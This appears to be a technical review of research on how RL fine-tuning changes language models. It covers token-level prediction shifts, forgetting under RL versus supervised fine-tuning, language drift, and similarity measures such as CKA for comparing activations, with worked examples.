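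They then trained the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B with DAPO and tracked how its entropy changed. After 1,360 steps, 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were also in the base model's top fifth, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Entropy changed mostly where it was already high. They also trained models using only the highest-entropy 20% of tokens in each batch. The 32-billion-parameter model then averaged 70.7% accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6% when trained on all tokens. The difference was smaller at 14 billion parameters (64.4% against 61.4%) and negligible at 8 billion (54.2% against 53.7%). Using only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

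*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) also found that, in GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest updates fell on a small group of high-entropy tokens. Softmax makes this likely. When the model draws a token with probability p, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that token's score is 1 − p. This is 0.5 for a token drawn at 50% but only 0.001 for one drawn at 99.9%. A confident prediction therefore gets a large gradient only when the model draws an alternative, which is rare.

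The Qwen Pilot Team only partly agrees with Wang and colleagues. The team also found that the base model was confident at most unchanged positions, and that SimpleRL made most of its changes where the base model was uncertain. But DAPO changed predictions at positions where the base model was anywhere from very uncertain to very confident, so RL can change even confident predictions.

Wang and colleagues used DAPO too, so the algorithm can't explain the disagreement. A more likely explanation is that the two groups measured different things. If the base model gives token A 99% and token B 1%, and RL reverses them, the entropy stays at 0.056 nats, but the JS divergence is 0.64, close to its maximum. Wang and colleagues also averaged over all positions with similar entropy, which can hide rare changes. Suppose 80% of positions are confident, and RL changes 2% of those and 20% of the uncertain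 ones. The average change at confident positions is then small, but they still account for 29% of all changes. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* found that base-model entropy was 5 to 12 times higher where the ranking changed. That finding is likewise compatible with some confident predictions changing.

Researchers also disagree about whether high-entropy tokens are forks in the reasoning. High entropy means that several continuations are likely, but the choice between them may not affect the answer. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly line breaks or terms such as "sqrt" and "times", while "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" were among the tokens with the lowest probability. Wang and colleagues had ranked words by their average entropy, which may explain some of the difference.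 According to *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), average token entropy mixes different kinds of uncertainty and does not consistently track reasoning performance.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

To test whether the changed predictions matter for accuracy, the Qwen Pilot Team had two models write answers together, a procedure it calls cross-sampling. In the forward version, the base model does most of the writing:

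1. Both models compute their next-token distributions for the text so far.
2. If the JS divergence is at or below a threshold, such as 0.03, the base model draws the next token.
3. If it is above the threshold, the RL-tuned model draws the token.
4. The token joins the text, and the procedure repeats.

In the reverse version, the RL-tuned model generated most of the answer and the base model supplied the tokens at high-divergence positions. The team also capped the number of swaps, and once the cap was reached, the main model generated the rest of the answer alone. This shows how accuracy changes with each additional swap.

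The table gives the average number of swaps per answer that brought accuracy roughly to the other model's level. It leaves out cases where both models drew the same token.

| RL-tuned model and test | Tokens inserted | Swaps | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | RL into base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | base into RL | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
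| DAPO, AIME 2024 | RL into base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | base into RL | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | RL into base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | base into RL | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | RL into base | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | base into RL | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

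Accuracy rose or fell gradually as the number of swaps increased, and even the first few made a measurable difference. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 swapped tokens scored slightly above the SimpleRL model, though with only 30 problems this could be due to chance. When the team inserted the DAPO model's tokens at random positions as a control, accuracy improved much less for the same number of swaps, so the position of the swaps matters.

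Some of the forward result follows from the design. With a threshold of zero, the RL-tuned model would write every token on which the two models differ, so the mixture would behave exactly like the RL-tuned model. For a version of the rule based on KL, the team proves that the divergence between the mixture's answers and the RL-tuned model's is at most the threshold times the expected number of unswapped tokens. With a threshold of 0.03 and 1,000 unswapped tokens, this allows up to 30 nats, far too much to guarantee equal accuracy, so the experiment was needed to show that so few swaps are enough.

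Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result with a simpler rule. They replaced the base model's token with the RL-tuned model's only where the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. This recovered about 90% of the RL-tuned model's gain in first-try accuracy on the AIME problems, and the whole gain on MATH-500.

But a small share of borrowed tokens can greatly change the rest of the text. In the same experiment, the base model's answers nearly doubled in length, to an average of 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the RL-tuned model's. The base model still wrote 96% of the tokens, but the borrowed tokens changed the text it was continuing.

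Not every swapped token is a recognisable step in the reasoning. The Qwen Pilot Team notes that many of the substitutes were plausible and often meant the same as the originals to a human reader, yet they lowered accuracy when inserted into the RL-tuned model's answers. The experiments show that these choices together affect accuracy, but not that each one is a decision about how to solve the problem.

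The team also tried to use token-level divergence to improve training. In DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they added up to 15% to the weight of tokens whose predictions had just changed most, and average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Reducing the weight of those tokens by up to 15% worked almost as well, at 44.9%, so we can infer little from these results about which tokens matter.

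### Limits of the token-by-token comparison

*Sparse but Critical* reports the percentages of unchanged positions only for text that the RL-tuned model wrote. The models could disagree at a different rate on the base model's own answers, which may include mistakes, repetitions or abandoned attempts that the RL-tuned model avoids.

The cross-sampling results suggest that disagreement may be more common in text written mostly by the base model. In the forward experiment with SimpleRL on AIME 2024, where the base model wrote most of the text, the divergence exceeded 0.03 at 7.6% of tokens or more. In the SimpleRL model's own answers, the divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different cut-offs and averages, but it is a reason not to treat 98% as a fixed property of the two models.

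The measurements also cover only the final output. In a summary of its work, the Qwen Pilot Team says it studied next-token distributions because they are observable, while a model's parameters are hard to interpret. We can't tell from the number of changed predictions how many internal computations changed, because one new internal signal, such as a stronger tendency to check earlier steps, could alter the prediction at dozens of positions in an answer.

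RL could also change the model internally at every position but noticeably change its predictions at only a few. Suppose RL adds 3 to the score of the model's top token everywhere. If that token had a probability of 50%, with one alternative, its probability rises to 95%, and the JS divergence is about 0.15 nats. If it already had a probability of 99.9%, it rises to 99.995%, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The internal change is the same size at both positions, but a researcher who looked only at the predictions would count only the first as changed.

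## Why does RL often stay closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning, and does the distance predict forgetting?

In the token-level comparisons, SFT changed the base model's predictions at more positions than RL did. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim that RL tends to find solutions close to the base model in KL divergence. They also claim that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts the extent of forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before fine-tuning. Later studies have mostly confirmed that RL causes little forgetting, but they give weaker support for the link between KL divergence and forgetting.

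### Learning a new task and keeping the old ones

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or tool use. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. The SFT runs trained on given answers to the same prompts, which came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and programming.

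Comparing single runs could mislead, because a model that learns little in training also forgets little. Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. The RL models improved on the new task with hardly any change in their scores on the old benchmarks, while the SFT models lost old abilities as they improved. With SFT, even a small gain in mathematics came with a sharp loss, while in the other two tasks most of the loss came as the model approached its highest accuracy. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

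The pattern also appeared in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm. It learned to pick up a can in simulation, and its performance at opening and closing drawers was the measure of forgetting.

### ParityMNIST and the forgetting law

RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task, ParityMNIST. A network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different output distributions can therefore get a perfect score, as with language.

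The three-layer network first trained jointly on 500 images each from ParityMNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Fine-tuning then used only the digits, and forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothing. RL rewarded any label with the same parity as the digit. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another randomly labelled each even digit 0 or 4 and each odd digit 1 or 5.

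When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against the forward KL, KL(base || tuned), on the digit images, the RL and SFT runs fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For the language models, it accounted for 71%. The researchers attribute the other 29% to noise in the estimates, noting that the fit's errors average zero. But that is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so the 29% could also come from causes of forgetting that KL doesn't capture.

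They then tested other measures as predictors:

| Measure of change | R² on ParityMNIST |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |

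L1 is the sum of the absolute differences, and L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. Fisher weighting gives more weight to the parameters that most affect the outputs, here on the old task. Even with this weighting, weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. Activation change did not predict forgetting consistently across training objectives, because the same amount of drift went with different amounts of forgetting under different objectives.

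All these figures come from the toy task, which uses a three-layer network with ten possible outputs, so they don't establish a ranking of measures for language models. They also don't show that activations are irrelevant to forgetting, because a raw distance counts every direction in activation space equally, including directions that later layers don't use.

### Why training on the model's own answers leads to a nearby solution

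The theoretical argument starts from rejection sampling, which means drawing answers from the base model and keeping only the correct ones. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and only A and B are correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Base model | Rejection sampling | SFT on answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | yes | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | no | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| D | no | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
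| Reverse KL from base (nats) | | 0 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

Both of the new distributions are always right, but the second is much further from the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that rejection sampling gives the smallest possible reverse KL. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

KL(q || base) = KL(q || base given success) − log(base success rate)

The last term is −log 0.4 = 0.92 nats for every q. The first term is zero only if q keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers, here three to one. SFT on answer B ignores those proportions, which adds log 4, or 1.39 nats.

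Their theorem extends this to a whole run of policy-gradient training, the family of RL methods that includes GRPO. In the theorem, training alternates between two steps. The first takes the current model's successful answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and the second fits the model to that distribution. Repeated enough times, these steps lead to the successful model with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point, among those the network can represent.

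The theorem assumes a reward of 0 or 1, a finite set of answers and a base model that sometimes succeeds. The models the network can represent must form an exponential family and include a successful one. Each fitting step must be exact, or the errors across all steps must add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family, so real training may not reach the minimum.

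The condition on fitting errors is also hard to meet, because an ordinary update takes only one small step towards the target. In the four-answer example, suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer. The policy gradient for each score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, so A's score rises three times as fast as B's at first. If training follows this gradient in very small steps until the model is right 90% of the time, A has a probability of about 0.83 and B about 0.07. The ratio of A to B is then about twelve to one instead of three to one, and it keeps growing. This narrowing resembles the loss of variety in the pass@k studies.

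Even so, the model's forward KL from the base model is 0.82 nats at that point, close to the minimum of 0.75 for 90% accuracy. A model that reaches the same accuracy by giving B a probability of 0.89 and A 0.01 is 1.88 nats away, even if it keeps the base model's proportions among wrong answers. Policy gradients therefore tend strongly towards nearby solutions but are not guaranteed to find the nearest one.

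The theorem concerns reverse KL, while the forgetting law uses forward KL. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) helps connect them by splitting forward KL into three parts. One depends only on the change in success rate, and the other two measure changes in relative probability among the right answers and among the wrong answers. If a model keeps the base model's relative probabilities within each group, the last two parts are zero, so for a given success rate that model minimises KL in both directions.

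### Testing the explanation

If distance from the base model causes forgetting, SFT should also forget little when its training answers come from the successful distribution nearest to the base model. ParityMNIST is simple enough that this distribution can be calculated for every image. The calculation keeps the network's existing probabilities for labels of the right parity and rescales them. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution retained more than RL did at the same accuracy. In a second test, SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network matched that network on both tasks. These tests are the best evidence in *RL's Razor* that the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm, but both used ParityMNIST, which is a toy task.

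RL's smaller KL could come from training on the current model's answers or from lowering the probability of wrong ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the chemistry questions with four objectives:

| | Current model's own answers | Fixed answers from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |
| Right answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |

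SimPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, while 1–0 Reinforce raises the probability of the model's correct answers and doesn't use the rest. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce had similar trade-offs and small KL shifts, but models trained with SimPO forgot about as readily as those trained with SFT. So training on the model's own answers was the important difference, at least on this task.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, SFT on a larger model's answers gained 11.1 points but lost 38.5 points on average across other tasks. GRPO gained 14.6 points with no average loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty changed little in most of their settings, and a simpler RL algorithm without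 GRPO's advantage estimate also caused little forgetting.

One result from Chen and colleagues fits the theory badly. In "Self-SFT", the initial model answers the prompts, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. This is rejection sampling from the base model, which according to the lemma produces the successful distribution nearest to that model. Yet Self-SFT caused much more forgetting than RL. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared.

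A likely reason is that the model trains on only a limited set of samples from the distribution. Repeated training on a fixed set of answers can raise their probability far above what the base model gives them. Training on fresh answers would correct for this. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may also matter. With a rate ten times smaller, Self-SFT forgot less but also learned less.

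### Replications and criticisms

Other comparisons also find that models forget little under RL. In *GFT* (2026), SFT moved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B furthest from its starting point and reduced its accuracy on general reasoning tests the most, while GRPO kept it close. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports negligible losses in instruction following when developers continued training DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with RL.

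The size of SFT's disadvantage is less certain. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that earlier studies chose SFT settings that caused unnecessary forgetting. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered new-task accuracy by 1.03 percentage points but reduced the loss on old abilities by 9.27 points. They also repeated the MMLU experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and found SFT settings that matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting.

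This result weakens the claim that SFT forgets because it trains on answers the model didn't generate. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best trade-offs across many settings, which answers part of the criticism, but the lowest SFT learning rate in their language-model runs was 0.00001. The result doesn't refute the forgetting law, since SFT at a lower learning rate may forget less because it keeps the KL divergence from the base model smaller. Joshi and colleagues found no warning signs of forgetting in how far the weights had moved or in the loss on the new task.

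They still found some advantage for on-policy training. They compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own answers and its teacher is a copy of itself that has seen the given solution. Self-distillation gave good retention over a wider range of learning rates than SFT did. When they tuned both methods for learning and retention together, SFT was competitive on science and tool use. On bar-exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

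The source of the SFT answers also affects forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical model predicts that RL strengthens every successful strategy the base model already has, while SFT strengthens only those in the training answers. SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, whose style was presumably closer to Qwen3-32B's. After SFT, the Qwen model even beat the RL-tuned models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training task.

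The predictions of simplified theories depend on what they assume about the starting model. Chen and colleagues represented a model's abilities as one or two bell curves. With a single curve, an objective like SFT's caused slightly less forgetting than one like RL's, but it caused more when old and new abilities had separate curves. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, with two curves, ideal SFT on new data alone reduces the weight of the old curve to zero. RL preserves the old curve in that analysis, largely because the set-up includes the old behaviour in RL's target.

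Direct tests of the forgetting law have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues report that KL and forgetting did not always go together in their runs. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared several ways of teaching new facts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On one dataset, a larger KL went with more forgetting. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, the correlation between KL and loss of instruction following was often negative. Each correlation used only six data points, so this is weak evidence against the law, but it does not confirm the law either.

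Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that an RL-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept more of its old abilities than an SFT-tuned version, even though its KL from the base model was larger. This isn't a clean counterexample to the law that KL predicts forgetting, because the RL run continued from the SFT model and they measured KL on the old tasks, while the law uses KL on the new task.

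One reason to expect exceptions to the law is that forgetting depends on how a model's predictions change on old tasks, but the law relies on KL measured on text about the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the KL on text that the earlier model would produce for an old task to bound the loss of reward on that task. A small KL on new text offers such protection only if the new data resemble the old. For example, a model could change little on chemistry questions and still change a great deal on poems. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation of why larger shifts on a new task disrupt old abilities.

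It is also unclear how much of the measured forgetting is lost knowledge. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the drop came from tests where the model had to write an answer, such as programming, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. A model may still have the knowledge but fail to express it in the form the test requires.

### Does RL allow unlimited drift?

Sullivan and Koller (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They study language drift, the strange or illegible wording that sometimes appears in a model's written reasoning. They define it as KL(human || model), the divergence of the model from an unknown distribution of human language, and prove three results.

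The first is that RLVR sets no upper limit on this drift. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model could replace every "plus" in its reasoning with "banana" and score just as well. The second is that SFT has a finite limit, because its loss covers the reasoning text as well as the answer. That limit may be very large, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular SFT run can drift further than an RL run.

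Their third result is that any limit on language drift also limits the reward a model can reach. Forward KL rises when a model's wording becomes strange, but it also rises when the model stops making mistakes that people make. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a model that is right 99.99% of the time can be only 0.6 nats away, provided its reasoning otherwise stays as human as before. The distance grows slowly but without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

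These results are compatible with *RL's Razor*. Sullivan and Koller treat an RL run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and they prove which outcomes are possible under that condition. Shenfeld and colleagues study which of those outcomes gradient training tends to reach. The two papers also use different reference points, human language and the base model, and a model can move away from either one while staying close to the other.

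Sullivan and Koller propose that the outcome depends on whether the task is new to the model. If the base model can already solve it, RL raises the probability of existing solutions. If not, RL must find new behaviour, which may come with odd wording. They trained three pretrained models on GSM8K arithmetic, with five runs per method. To estimate legibility, they showed other models part of a solution, without the question, and asked them to guess its final answer.

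| Base model | Accuracy before | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility, RLVR minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The "before" column also counts correct answers after which the model kept writing new questions. Qwen often did this, so much of its gain from RL came from learning to stop. The RL-tuned Llama and Gemma models wrote text that was harder to follow than their SFT counterparts did, even when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints of similar accuracy.

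The pattern fits their hypothesis, but three small models on one dataset can't establish it. The legibility scores also compare RL with SFT on worked solutions, and that SFT teaches a model to write clear solutions. The scores don't measure how far either model moved from its base, so they can't test Shenfeld and colleagues' claim.

The lemma in *RL's Razor* implies that learning tasks the base model rarely solves requires larger changes. The minimum reverse KL for perfect accuracy is 0.92 nats in the four-answer example, but 13.8 nats if the base model succeeds once in a million attempts. RL would rarely see a success to reward at that rate, so a real run would have to reach perfect accuracy through many intermediate models. Each update may stay close to the model before it, but the reward does not pull the wording back towards the original model's. The runs in *RL's Razor* made a single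 pass through the data on tasks where the base model could already earn some reward, so they provide little evidence about drift under those conditions.

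## How is a change in activations measured?

KL divergence compares two models' predictions and doesn't directly measure changes in their internal layers. To measure those changes, researchers run both models on the same texts and save the activation vector at a chosen layer and token. This gives a pair of vectors for each text, x from the base model and y from the RL-tuned model. Several measures can summarize these pairs as one number, but each is insensitive to some kinds of change.

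### Distances between matching vectors

The relative L2 change, ‖y − x‖ / ‖x‖, is the length of the difference between the new activation vector y and the original vector x, divided by the length of x. It is zero only if the two vectors are identical. But it counts every difference, including those that later layers cancel or never use, and a few very large coordinates can determine most of its value.

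Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine between x and y is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) defines representation drift at a layer as one minus the average cosine over all texts. For vectors of equal length, the relative L2 change is √(2(1 − cos)), so even a cosine of 0.99 means the vector moved by 14% of its length.

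Cosines also stay high when all the vectors share a large component. Suppose a layer gives (10, 1) for correct solutions and (10, −1) for wrong ones, and training swaps the two. The second coordinate reverses for every text, but the cosine between each text's old and new vectors is still 0.98. If there are as many correct solutions as wrong ones, subtracting each model's average vector first would make every cosine −1.

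The mean shift is the average of the tuned model's activation vectors minus the average of the base model's. It captures what RL added to the activations on all texts alike, but misses changes that cancel out across texts. A mean shift can affect behaviour, because adding a fixed vector to a model's activations is a common way to steer it, for example towards longer or more cautious answers.

The average squared length of the change y − x equals the squared length of the mean shift plus the average squared deviation from it, so we can calculate the mean shift's share of the total. If that share is 90%, RL acted at that layer much like a steering vector.

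### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same texts relative to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Put the base model's vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the tuned model's in the rows of Y, and subtract from each column its average. Linear CKA is then

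CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CKA can also be computed from two square tables, one for each model, containing the dot products of the centred vectors for every pair of texts. CKA is the cosine similarity between the tables when each is flattened into a single vector. It is 1 if the tables are proportional, and 0 if no coordinate in one model is linearly correlated with any coordinate in the other.

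Rotating all of one model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them along one direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should behave this way. Older measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are unaffected by any invertible linear change, including stretching. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many coordinates as there are texts. For a model with 2,048 coordinates per vector, it would therefore be useless with 2,000 texts.

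CKA ignores rotations, which makes sense when comparing networks trained separately. But an RL-tuned model starts with the base model's coordinates, so a rotation would be a real change that CKA would miss.

### Four points worked by hand

Suppose each activation vector in a layer has only two numbers, and four texts give the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in the base model. Their average is (0, 0), so centring doesn't change them.

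If training rotates every point by 90 degrees, the tuned model gives (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). XᵀX and YᵀY both have 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each has a norm of √8. YᵀX has the entries 0, −2, 2 and 0, whose squares sum to 8. CKA is therefore 8 / (√8 × √8) = 1, although the cosine between each vector's old and new positions is 0.

If training instead adds (3, 0) to every point, centring subtracts it and restores the original points. CKA is again exactly 1, as it would be for any constant vector, however large. CKA therefore cannot detect a change that acts like a steering vector.

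The table adds four other changes. The first two columns are averages over the four points, and the third is the length of the mean shift.

| Change to the four points | Relative L2 | Cosine | Mean shift | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all by 90° | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Add (3, 0) to all | 3 | 0.16 | 3 | 1 |
| Double all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Triple the horizontal coordinate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.78 |
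| Add (3, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, −1) only | 1.5 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Move (1, 0) to (10, 0) | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.55 |

CKA detects stretching that cosine similarity misses, but only cosine similarity detects rotation. CKA also varies greatly depending on whether the same vector is added to the activations for all the texts or only half. If RL added the same vector to the activations for mathematics problems but not for other texts, CKA would be 1 on a sample of mathematics problems and much lower on a mixed sample.

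These figures also depend on the centring, which papers don't always mention beside the formula. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026), for example, prints the formula without it. Without centring, adding (3, 0) to every point would reduce the score from 1 to 0.07.

The rotation also shows how a model can keep information but store it differently. A classifier that separates left from right in the base model would fail on the rotated points, but a new classifier that separates up from down would work perfectly. Nabi reports something similar for Qwen3-0.6B and a public checkpoint trained by GRPO. At each layer in each model, Nabi took the direction from the average activation for 200 factual questions to the average for 200 mathematics problems. The cosine between the two models' directions averaged only 0.45, but a newly trained probe could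 separate the factual questions from the mathematics problems perfectly in either model.

For probes, some of this apparent rotation may be estimation error. With 400 texts and 1,024 coordinates, many directions separate the groups, so even two probes fitted to the same model could point in different directions. Fitting the probe twice in the base model, on different halves of the texts, would show how much its direction varies without RL.

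### Outliers, dominant directions and small samples

In the last row of the table, one point moved and the other three stayed where they were, yet CKA fell to 0.55. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived how far such a change can lower it. If one of n points moves ever further away in one model, CKA approaches

[1/(n − 1)] × (‖x‖² / average squared length) × √D

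where x is the point's original position after centring and D is the effective number of dimensions, which is high if the activations vary about equally in many directions. For the four points this limit is 0.47. With 10,000 texts, a D of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical length, it is about 0.001, although 9,999 of the 10,000 vectors are identical in the two models.

An outlier that both models share has the opposite effect. Suppose the points are (100, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and training reverses the sign of the last three. CKA is still 0.9996, because the distant point accounts for nearly all the variation. Many language models produce such an outlier because they give the first token of a text a far longer vector than the rest. Researchers who use individual tokens as data points should check the result without that token.

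CKA can be low even when a later layer can still use the activations in the same way. Davari and colleagues prove that if a flat boundary separates the activations of two groups of texts, moving one group away from the other can lower CKA while the same boundary still separates them with the same margins. They also trained networks to have a high or low CKA with little change in their output.

Directions with a large spread dominate CKA as well. If the activations spread ten times as far along one direction as along another, deleting the second direction leaves CKA at 0.99995. But a direction with a small spread can still carry information that the network needs.

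Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on BERT, an earlier language model. They deleted the principal components (directions of variation) of its last layer, starting with the smallest. The change measured by CKA didn't exceed the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting weights until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a probe's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

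Small samples tend to raise CKA, which makes two models look more alike than they are. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a hundred random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so any two such sets have almost the same table of dot products. For two unrelated sets of random numbers with p coordinates and n texts, CKA is about p/(n + p). With 2,048 coordinates, that is 0.95 for 100 texts, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.17 for 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect is usually smaller.

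*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version of CKA for this reason. A researcher can also shuffle the texts for one model, so that each vector is paired with the wrong one, to see how high the score is by chance. For vision models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images. A version of CKA that gives more weight to nearby points still varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images.

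### Neighbours and subspaces

CKNNA applies the CKA calculation only to pairs of texts that are close together in both models. For each text, the researcher finds the k nearest other texts in each model and keeps the pairs that appear in both lists. The researcher then multiplies the two models' centred dot products for each of these pairs and adds up the results. Dividing this sum by the corresponding sums for each model with itself puts the score on the same scale as CKA. Distant outliers matter less than they do in CKA, but the score doesn't measure how whole groups of texts lie relative to one another, and it depends on the choice of k. It also doesn't detect a constant shift, at least if neighbours are chosen by distance, because such a shift leaves all distances unchanged.

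A CKNNA score depends on which pairs of neighbours each sum in the formula includes. Suppose each text has ten nearest neighbours, training replaces five of them, and all the dot products between neighbours are equal. In the formula that Shenfeld and colleagues print, all three sums include only the pairs shared by both models, so the replaced neighbours are left out and the score is 1. If each model's own sum includes all ten of its neighbours, the score is 0.5. A CKNNA value is therefore hard to interpret without the code that computed it.

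CKA and neighbour-based measures can disagree even without outliers, because CKA depends on the sizes of distances as well as their order. If training changes distances of 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 4 and 9, every text keeps the same nearest neighbours, but CKA falls. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can order all distances identically, and so give every text the same neighbours, yet still fail a test based on CKA. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses only the order of distances. It ranks all pairs of texts by dissimilarity in each model and correlates the rankings (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

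Principal angles show whether the activations still vary mainly along the same directions. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) centres each model's activations and finds the k directions with the most variation. Each model's directions span a subspace, a flat slice of the full activation space. The paper finds the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, repeats this among directions at right angles to those already chosen until it has k angles, and averages them. The average is 0 degrees if the subspaces are identical and 90 degrees if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other.

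The angle between subspaces doesn't detect rearrangement within the subspace. For the four points, the subspace includes both dimensions when k = 2, so the angle is 0 for every change in the table. But if the points lie in a three-dimensional space and training rotates their plane 90 degrees about the horizontal axis, the two angles are 0 and 90 degrees, averaging 45 degrees, while CKA stays at 1.

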